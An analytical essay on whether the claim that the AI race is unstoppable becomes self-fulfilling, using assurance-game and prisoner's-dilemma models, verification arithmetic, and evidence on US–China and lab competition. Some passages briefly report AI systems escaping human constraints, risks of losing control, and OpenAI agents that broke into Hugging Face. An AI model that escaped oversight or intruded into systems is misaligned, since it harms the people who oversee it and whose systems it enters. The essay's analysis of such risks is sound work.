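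By these tests, the claim that nobody can stop the AI race is a self-fulfilling prophecy if four things are true. First, labs or governments would have held back if they had expected their rivals to do the same. Second, they race because they believe the claim. Third, their racing makes their rivals race. Fourth, they later conclude that the race was always unstoppable.

The claim fails the tests if the rivals would have raced anyway, because then it was true from the start. It also fails if a company wants to race for profit and uses the claim as an excuse, since changing the company's mind about its rivals wouldn't slow it down. Biggs has a similar doubt about Merton's main example. Merton thought that white Americans denied black Americans a decent education because they believed black people were less intelligent, but Biggs suspects that this belief was mostly a rationalisation of hatred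 and fear.

If enough people think superintelligence is coming, they may spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it, but they will still fail if it is impossible. A claim about how fast AI will develop can therefore become self-fulfilling more easily than a claim that superintelligence will arrive, because the pace of development depends more directly on how hard people try.

Self-fulfilling prophecies may be rarer than Merton's story suggests. Biggs found little evidence that bank runs often destroyed solvent banks. Studies of American banks in the 1930s, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932, found that the banks that failed were already weaker than the survivors. Solvent banks could survive a run because large depositors knew more about the banks' finances and left their money in. A false belief about an AI race should likewise do less damage if the main competitors are well informed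 about one another.

### Two games with almost the same payoffs

A simple game shows when expectations matter. Two sides each choose whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one side's payoffs, and the other side faces the same choice.

| | The other side restrains | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| This side restrains | 4 | 0 |
| This side races | 3 | 2 |

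Let p be the probability that the other side shows restraint. The expected payoff from restraint is 4p, and the expected payoff from racing is 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is better only if 4p > p + 2, which means p > 2/3.

At first, each side is 80% confident that the other will hold back. The expected payoff is 3.2 for holding back and 2.8 for racing, so both hold back and each gets 4. Then officials on both sides spend a year hearing that the race is unstoppable, and their confidence falls to 60%. The expected payoff is now 2.4 for holding back and 2.6 for racing, so both race and each gets 2. Neither side's preferences have changed, but each has now seen the other race, which seems to confirm what the officials heard.

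This is an assurance game, which other writers call a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game. Each side does best to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. The threshold is as high as 2/3 because holding back by mistake is worse than racing by mistake. A side loses 1 if it races when the other would have held back, and 2 if it holds back when the other races. Biggs uses a similar imbalance to explain bank runs, since a depositor loses little by withdrawing from a sound bank and may lose everything by leaving money in a failing one.

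A narrative can start the race even if only one side believes it. If American officials trust China but think China has stopped trusting them, they will expect China to race, so they will race too.

If the payoff for racing alone is 5 instead of 3, the expected payoff from racing is 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, which is more than the 4p from restraint for every possible value of p. Even a side that is certain of the other's restraint would get 5 by racing and only 4 by restraining. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint to a race. Beliefs about the other side no longer affect the choice, so neither a gloomy narrative nor a hopeful one would change whether they race.

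### What decides which game it is

The two games differ in whether a side would rather win a race against a restrained rival or have neither side race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) express this as a formula in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose whether to develop AGI carefully or accelerate. The first to build it receives a benefit, A, and the second receives a smaller benefit, B. If one country is careful and the other accelerates, the careful one comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm, c, which represents risks such as losing control of the AI.

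Accelerating is the better choice against a careful rival if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 25%. Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%, which is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2. If c is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, they are in an assurance game, and a country does better on average by being careful if it is more than 2/3 confident that the other will be. In this model, the threshold is always the gain from accelerating divided by the shared cost c, so the more dangerous a race looks, the less confident a country needs to be that its rival will be careful before choosing to be careful itself.

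Abraham and colleagues analyse both games, although their report's title mentions only the prisoner's dilemma. They expect countries to keep accelerating until the countries share a view of the risks and have ways to coordinate.

Their model assumes that exactly one of the countries will build AGI, so it takes the arrival claim for granted and covers only how fast they will go. It also assumes that one hasty country is enough to impose all of c, so a country facing a hasty rival can't reduce the danger by being careful. If two hasty countries are in fact more dangerous than one, restraint requires less trust than the formula suggests.

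In a second version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and each can punish the other for accelerating. Both countries can then keep holding back even if a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. This requires that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, and that the countries do better before it arrives when both are careful than when both hurry. Restraint is harder to sustain if they expect AGI soon, because they then expect to have little time to punish each other.

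### The dispute over the real race

Katja Grace argued in Time in 2023 that AI is not an arms race. Critics could object that companies were plainly racing and said so themselves. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) replies that what people are doing may not be in their interests. She imagines several cities, each struggling to drag a huge wooden horse through its gates before its enemies can get one. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. The fact that other cities are hauling in horses doesn't give a city a reason to want the biggest one.

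This distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing great risks on others and to dismiss attempts at coordination. Both arguments require incentives that actually reward speed. Grace shows that we can't infer such incentives from the fact that people are racing. They may still exist, since a company may have good commercial reasons to hurry through several profitable models before it reaches a dangerous one.

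Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make a more detailed argument about states. They start from what supporters of a race usually assume, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that these assumptions also make a race extremely dangerous:

- A nuclear-armed rival that expected to be at another state's mercy would have reason to attack its data centres first.
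- A system able to defeat the armed forces of a superpower would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and a race would leave them little time to learn how to control it.
- The few people in charge of such a system could dominate their own country, so an American victory might end American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer joint restraint to a race, which makes this an assurance game. But an assurance game can require a lot of trust or only a little, and their own examples differ widely. In one, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, so it builds. To hold back, it would need to be more than 90% confident that China would too. Their payoff table, by contrast,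 implies that a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. (This assumes that they accidentally swapped the payoffs for a lone racer and a lone restrainer, since the printed table contradicts their explanation.)

Others think states will always race because they fear losing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that an arms control agreement would be very unstable because a state that broke it could quickly gain a decisive lead. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent for superintelligence. A country can build nuclear weapons and keep them in reserve, but if superintelligence is as dangerous as safety advocates fear, building it is the same as using it. A country that didn't build it would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom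 is well above 50%.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, quotes both men and replies with a calculation in which doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. A lone racer with a 10% chance of causing doom has a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 9, for an average of zero, the same as if nobody builds. Above 10%, each side prefers joint restraint to racing alone, and the game is an assurance game. Ash's 50% figure would be right only if doom were no worse than winning is good.

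The post also correctly points out that the fear of losing never turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, because it doesn't affect the choice between joint restraint and racing alone. But the fear does mean that each side needs more confidence that its rival will hold back before it will do the same. If the payoff for restraining alone were −3 instead of 0 in the first game above, the required confidence would rise from 2/3 to 5/6. A narrative that makes defeat sound unbearable can therefore start a race without changing anyone's opinion of the rival's intentions.

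In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states deciding whether to pause, and the type of game they play depends on the circumstances. Both pause without needing trust if an uncontrolled superintelligence looks bad enough, and both race if the danger looks mild, especially when they are equally advanced. Between these extremes are assurance games, as well as lopsided cases in which the leader prefers to pause but the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it, so reassuring the laggard would not stop it from racing.

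In the model, confidence that superintelligence is feasible also encourages racing, while moderate doubt widens the range of conditions in which a pause is rational. A claim that superintelligence is coming can therefore promote a race even if it doesn't mention rivals. Warnings about its dangers discourage racing, because states act on the danger they perceive. The model can't show which effect is stronger in practice, and its assumption that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe comes from surveys of researchers who disagree widely.

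*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, questions even the belief that a state should race if its rival does. They argue that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability and draws people away from it. Their payoff table makes racing the better response to a racing rival, but they say they remain unsure that it is. If restraint were better even against a racing rival, neither side would need to trust the other to hold back.

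### When more knowledge makes a race riskier

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assumed that a race was already under way and asked how careful the competitors would be. In their model, each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

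A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. A team with enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The table shows the chance of disaster that the model's formulas give when the maximum capability is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
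|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk because teams can see when cutting precautions would benefit them. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. With enmity of 1, a leader whose capability is 0.3 higher than the runner-up's has to lower its safety level to 0.3. If it chose 0.5, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.2, and would prefer even that small chance of success to the leader's victory.

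Ignorance is safest throughout the model, but other results depend on the values chosen. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each knows everyone's. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but if the maximum capability is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

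The model also excludes possibilities that matter a great deal for AI: a team might decline to race, precautions might help it build better AI, and a disaster might be worse than victory by its most hated rival. Roussel and colleagues found assurance games only after they let states pause and let catastrophe be worse than defeat. Even the finding that information is dangerous may not hold in other models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms can agree to slow down, and hidden capabilities make the slower pace harder to sustain.

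The effect of enmity is easier to trust, since a team that can accept a rival's success has less reason to take risks to prevent it. Narratives can therefore also do harm by increasing enmity. Persuading each of two teams that the other's victory would be a catastrophe might raise enmity from 0.5 to 1. If each team knows only its own capability, that raises the chance of disaster in the table from 19% to 33%, even though both teams were already racing.

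### Races against rivals who were not running

*Are you really in a race?*, an essay by Haydn Belfield, describes two American efforts that were based on a mistaken belief that the country was in a race. Scientists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first, but Germany decided against a full-scale programme. In the late 1950s, American experts believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own force to close a "missile gap" that didn't exist.

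Neither case clearly passes all of Biggs's tests. Germany never raced for the bomb, so that belief stayed false. The Soviet Union did build hundreds of long-range missiles in the 1960s, probably in part because of the American build-up, but its leaders also had other reasons, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis. These cases are good evidence that a mistaken belief can make one side race, but weaker evidence that it makes the other side race too. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) adds that some sprints for new weapons are justified, and recommends gathering intelligence about rivals and assessing it soberly.

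*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' unsafe choices in a short, simplified race were associated with what their opponents did and with falling behind. The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analyses, which they warn don't isolate cause and effect. The experiment also gave every player a rival, so it can't show what people would do if they merely believed they had one.

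*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China doesn't yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence, and warns that the United States could provoke a race with it.

### How verification builds confidence

Even if AI is an assurance game, a more hopeful narrative would not be enough to prevent a race, according to Katzke and Futerman, Abraham and colleagues, and the forum post. They all argue that the competitors lack a way to check on one another. Without one, a government has no good reason to stake its survival on encouraging speeches.

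An inspection that finds no sign of racing raises p, the confidence that the other side is holding back. Suppose a government starts out 60% confident, below the 2/3 needed for restraint in the first game above. Its inspectors would catch a racing rival 80% of the time and would never accuse an innocent one. If they find nothing, the government's confidence should rise to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or about 88%, which is enough for restraint. If they would catch a racing rival only 20% of the time, finding nothing would raise its confidence to just 65%, and it should still race.

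Inspection can also help in a prisoner's dilemma, if it exposes cheating early enough for the other side to respond. In the second game, racing alone yields a payoff of 5. If inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a side that cheats, after which both sides race and get 2 each, cheating yields 2.6 on average. That is less than the 4 each side gets from joint restraint, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Inspection fails if the cheating side can gain a decisive lead before anyone notices, which is Aschenbrenner's worry.

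Merton also put little faith in persuasion. He thought institutions could stop self-fulfilling prophecies, and his main example was deposit insurance. An average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year in the period around the 1929 crash. In the 12 years after the government introduced federal deposit insurance and other banking laws, the average was 28. The economy's recovery and the failure of the weakest banks must explain part of this fall. But insurance removed a reason to panic, because a depositor who stayed calm during a bank run no longer lost everything. An equivalent for AI would reduce the disadvantage of being the only side that restrains itself, perhaps by preserving that side's ability to catch up. If that raised the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1 in the first game, the confidence each side needs that the other will restrain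 itself would fall from 2/3 to 1/2.

Inspecting AI development would be difficult. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often reveal military secrets too. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspecting superintelligence projects because they expect them to look different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy. That expectation seems doubtful because the labs closest to superintelligence train general-purpose models and sell them to the public. Rendall and colleagues also point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles.

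If the Armstrong model is right, inspectors might also encourage competitors to cut precautions by revealing how close they are to each other. Inspectors could reduce this risk by checking what developers do rather than what their models can do. For example, they could confirm that no training run exceeds an agreed amount of computing power, but not report how well the resulting models perform. Some risk would remain, because the size of a training run is a clue to what the model can do.

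Even if an agreement would depend on verification, narratives still matter because governments have to decide to build an inspection system. Building one takes money and years of research and negotiation, and governments that think the race is unstoppable have little reason to make the effort. Without inspections, they will not have much reason to trust one another.

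## The evidence for a race between the United States and China

People who say that nobody can slow AI down usually point to China. According to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, much of Washington's policy rests on the belief that the two countries are in a decisive race for AGI and that the winner will keep a permanent advantage. Those who hold this belief conclude that the United States should go as fast as it can and deny China chips. Graylin accepts that the competition is real but thinks this account needs closer examination.

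The belief combines three claims: that China is competing in AI, that it is trying to build superintelligence before the United States does, and that it would carry on if the United States slowed down. Each needs its own evidence. A country could compete hard to sell factory software but have little interest in superintelligence. It could also want superintelligence but agree to wait if it feared losing control of it. An American slowdown would be futile only if the third claim were true.

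### China is competing

There is little doubt that the United States and China are racing to develop AI. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026), a survey of AI around the world, Zhou Li describes governments and companies everywhere committing huge resources to a fierce contest. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came fourth when the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared 189 models. DeepSeek and Zhipu soon released strong models of their own. All three companies published their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so anyone can download and run them. Zhou concludes that the gap with the United States is narrowing, though American labs have since released stronger models.

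Spending is harder to compare. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which sold services to the Pentagon, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* suggests that the United States spends more, noting that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But this compares one Chinese start-up with the best-funded American one, and leaves out large companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

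Low spending on computing power might also reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of ambition. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how American export controls made advanced chips harder for Chinese developers to obtain. DeepSeek trained two of its best-known models on the H800, a chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier controls.

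China restricts some AI exports too. In August 2020 the government added recommendation algorithms to its list of controlled technologies, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. But it has let Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu publish the weights of the models that Zhou describes, which would be surprising if it were secretly racing to superintelligence.

### Is China trying to reach superintelligence first?

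Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the story that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). He and three colleagues developed the argument in *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 study of technology companies as power brokers. One of the four summarised it in the Transformer article.

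They examined congressional testimony, lobbying, advertisements, and the money and careers that connect technology firms with government. In 2017, for instance, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete with it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. (Transformer discloses that its own main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is among the organisations that helped shape the Biden administration's thinking about the race.)

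This is good evidence about who spread the story and who gained from it. It can't show that the story is false, because a company can profit from a true warning. Chinese plans and conduct are more relevant, and Transformer reports several facts about them:

- The AI Plus programme, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.
- The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".
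- The government has made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power together, which a state project to build AGI would need.
- Several leading Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think it will need a body that can act in the physical world.

The absence of centralised computing power is the strongest of these pieces of evidence, because it concerns what the government does. Published plans are weaker evidence, because a government that had secretly decided to race would have good reason to publish the same plans, and one that changed its mind last month might not have published new ones yet.

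Rendall and colleagues write that China does not seem to be racing, "at any rate in public", and that neither country shows the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They rely mostly on other people's research on China, including Ó hÉigeartaigh's, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than a separate investigation would be. They also doubt that the US government has raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls and allowed NVIDIA to sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions.

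Chinese companies are more openly ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". Overall, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. But a company that automates AI research could reach superintelligence without planning to.

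The best-known official call for a race came in 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation is evidence that some American officials want a race. It would also give Chinese officials a reason to believe that the United States is racing.

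### Aschenbrenner's case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for racing, in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, doesn't require China to be racing already. He wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] mobilizes", and he expected it to mobilize once it understood what AGI could do.

He thought AI that can do AI research could speed up progress so much that a lead of a few months would separate a roughly human-level system from a far superhuman one. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote his view that the resulting military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. A country with a rival close behind would risk being overtaken if it stopped to fix a safety problem, while a country with a comfortable lead could "cash in" part of it and spend the time on safety. Once the United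 States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of superintelligence's peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference if China accepted limits on the technology's spread.

A lead would be useful if the United States had one and used it for safety work, but a race also makes the dangerous system arrive sooner. Suppose that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2034 with the United States six months ahead, and that racing would bring it forward to 2031 with an 18-month lead. Racing would add up to 12 months for safety work at the end but remove 36 months before that. This would be worthwhile only if a month of work at the end were worth more than three earlier months. That is possible, because researchers would then have access to the dangerous system and could use other advanced AI to study it.

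Rendall and colleagues share Katzke and Futerman's worries that a losing rival might attack and that winning the race might end American democracy. They add that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes American leaders would use their lead to work on safety.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) question whether a large lead is possible. Their evidence is how AI techniques have spread. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson infer that "racing ahead often accelerates competitors". They add that the race has no finish line, since the leader could make its advantage permanent only by conquering its rival or threatening to destroy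 it.

They acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and practical skill, which are harder to copy than an algorithm. They also consider that self-improving AI could widen a small lead, but expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit this effect. That expectation is the weakest part of their case, because AI already does a growing share of AI research and nobody knows how far the resulting acceleration will go. If it goes far enough, Aschenbrenner is right that a few months could be decisive, though the same acceleration would leave the winner very little time to make its system safe.

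### Chinese warnings about losing control

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"). In it, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

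The essay is evidence that people close to the Chinese leadership take loss of control seriously. Someone who takes that risk seriously has less reason to want superintelligence first, since being first would not protect them from it. But jacquesthibs notes that the essay may express only the journal's own view, and that some Chinese readers take the word for "explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

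Qing doesn't propose slowing down. He blames unnamed countries for repeatedly imposing export controls and damaging trust between the major powers, and suggests that cooperation begin with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief and climate warnings. Zhong Yan (2026) is more explicit in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Zhong Yan accepts that the danger is real but writes that the answer is certainly not to refuse to develop AI. These writers want China to develop AI and keep it under control, which is also what most American officials say they want.

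### The missile gap

In August 1958 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, after American satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four, and the United States already had several dozen missiles.

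| Soviet intercontinental missiles around 1961 | Number |
|---|---|
| 1958 estimate of what was possible by 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
| September 1961 estimate | 10–25 launchers |
| Actual number | About 4 |

The Americans went on building after they learned this, and by 1967 they had 1,054 intercontinental missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that year that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The air force and its suppliers wanted more missiles anyway, so the mistaken belief was not the only cause. But McNamara, who had helped make the decisions, thought that uncertainty about the Soviet Union had affected them.

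The early estimates were too high partly because analysts based them on how many missiles Soviet factories could build, although Soviet leaders had not decided to build nearly that many. Forecasters who infer China's aims from how many engineers and power stations it has risk the same mistake. Soviet statements were also unreliable, since Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Chinese statements could instead make a race look less likely than it is.

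### What would settle the question

Nobody has tested whether China would continue if the United States slowed down. Some evidence suggests that Chinese progress would slow too, at least for a while. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic found that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use to train their own models to imitate Anthropic's. Companies that learn this much from their rivals would advance more slowly if those rivals stopped advancing. But Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to keep improving their models whatever Americans do, and they now have considerable research abilities of their own.

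American talk of a race may also influence China's choice. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, reports that Chinese military researchers linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, to those of the United States. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, an American researcher who was at a conference in Shanghai at the time, told Transformer that a Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is one person's remark, but it describes how the claim that there is a race could start to become self-fulfilling.

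The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| What to watch | If China is racing anyway | If the narrative is making the race |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The state concentrates chips in one project without waiting for an American one | The state does so only after the United States starts or announces one |
| Open models | Labs stop publishing their best models once they catch up | Labs keep publishing unless American pressure increases |
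| A verified American slowdown | Chinese labs catch up and then push past the Americans | Chinese labs slow down too, or the government agrees to limits |

An American slowdown would be the most informative test if it lasted long enough. If Chinese labs were six months behind, their progress during the first six months would reveal little, because they would only be catching up with systems that Americans had already built. What they did after that would show whether they wanted to go further. OpenAI's pause in September was too short to test this, and its American competitors did not pause.

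A slowdown that included every leading American lab would be a damaging experiment for the United States if China pushed ahead. The United States could limit the damage by keeping its chip controls and announcing in advance that it would end the slowdown if Chinese training runs passed an agreed size. It could also use satellites to look for large new data centres first, as it once did for missile sites, although a photograph of a data centre can't show what its chips are training.

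## How AI companies have used the claim that someone else will build it

AI companies make the same argument about one another that American officials make about China. They reason that someone will build advanced AI whether or not they do, so abstaining would change little, and that they should build it because they would do so more safely than the others. The first step, the replaceability argument, only excuses a company for taking part, while the claim to be safer implies that it has something like a duty to do so.

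This reasoning depends on the claim that the technology will arrive, the claim that it would be futile for one particular company to hold back, and a comparison between that company and whoever would take its place.

### Glover's weapons scientist

In his 1975 article "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", the British philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but he thinks he may as well do it because someone else will take the job if he refuses. Many people feel uneasy about this excuse, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it if only consequences matter and the weapons will exist either way.

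Glover also discussed the excuse that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits each steal lunch from a different villager, who has a bowl of a hundred beans. On their next raid, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit makes any villager noticeably hungrier, yet all the bowls are empty again. Glover concluded that if it takes a hundred such acts to do a harm, each act does a hundredth of it. A company therefore can't excuse itself by saying it is only a small part of the industry.

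Replacement is a different problem. If another bandit is waiting to replace anyone who drops out, a bandit who goes home leaves the villagers just as hungry. But refusing can have side effects, such as encouraging others to refuse, and replacements are rarely equivalent. The next scientist may be slower, less able or hard to find. If an AI lab dropped out, the main factual questions would be how quickly rivals would absorb its engineers and customers, and whether anyone would follow its example.

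Some people reject the argument whether or not someone else would build the technology. Glover discussed the Soviet dissident Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who held that a person can refuse to take part in a lie even if the lie spreads throughout the world. An engineer who agrees with Solzhenitsyn can resign without first working out who will replace her.

### Five labs that could each leave

In a hypothetical AI industry led by five equally capable labs, closing one would delay advanced AI by a month, because its engineers, customers and chips would go to the other four. Closing all five would delay it by three years, because newcomers would have to start with much less than the labs had. The table gives invented figures for closing two, three or four labs.

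| Labs that have closed | Total delay | Delay added by the latest closure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 1 month |
| 2 | 3 months | 2 months |
| 3 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 4 | 16 months | 9 months |
| 5 | 36 months | 20 months |

Any lab that expects the other four to continue can truthfully say that closing would delay AI by only a month. If all five closed, the delay would be 36 months, which is 31 more than the sum of their separate estimates. No lab counts those 31 months, because each assumes that the others won't change what they do. The last lab to close would delay AI by 20 months, even though it takes the same action as the first.

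Even if every lab is right that its own leaving would change little, that can still be a bad reason for all of them to stay. A lab that accepts this can offer to close or slow down if the others do the same, and it loses almost nothing if they refuse. Whether they accept depends on whether each would rather stop together than keep building while the others stop. This preference distinguishes an assurance game from a prisoner's dilemma.

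Even a one-month delay may be worthwhile. If researchers used the month to cut the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, they would save 800,000 of the world's eight billion people on average. That gain has to be weighed against the harm of waiting longer for cures.

Real labs are close enough together that the delay from one of them closing could plausibly be short. Dario Amodei writes in his November 2026 essay that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If the leader closed tomorrow, a rival would probably reach the same point within a few months. The later effects are harder to judge, because the rival would have nobody ahead of it to copy and less reason to hurry.

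### Whether a careful lab makes the race safer

Every lab that argues someone else will build it anyway thinks it is more careful than its rivals, and they can't all be right. Even a lab that is right can make things worse, because it also affects how its rivals behave.

Suppose whoever builds superintelligence first would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A careful lab joins the race, with a 40% chance of coming first and a risk of only 5% if it does. But the extra competition leaves the other labs less time for testing, which raises their risk to 12%. The overall risk is now 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 12%, or 9.2%, so the careful lab has helped a little. If the competition had raised the others' risk to 14%, the overall risk would be 10.4%, and the careful lab would have made the world more dangerous by joining, even though it was much safer than its rivals.

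Amodei thinks Anthropic makes its rivals more careful. He wrote in November 2026 that the company was meant to make the whole industry less risky than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist, by starting a "Race to the Top" on safety. Recruitment is one way he tries to do this. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

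Amodei says the race to the top works better if Anthropic is the leading company, but he acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He doesn't think the better practices justify the faster race, because he considers even Anthropic's "woefully inadequate". He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can still influence its rivals when it isn't in the lead. If that is true, a careful lab could stay slightly behind the leaders and get much of the benefit while accelerating the race less.

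A better reason for a careful lab to stay near the frontier is that researchers need capable models to study. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models back then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares doing alignment research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That justifies access to strong models, but a government laboratory or an outside group with good access could do the same research without selling a product.

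### From Altman's email to Amodei's bus

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit structure so that the technology would belong to the world. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December.

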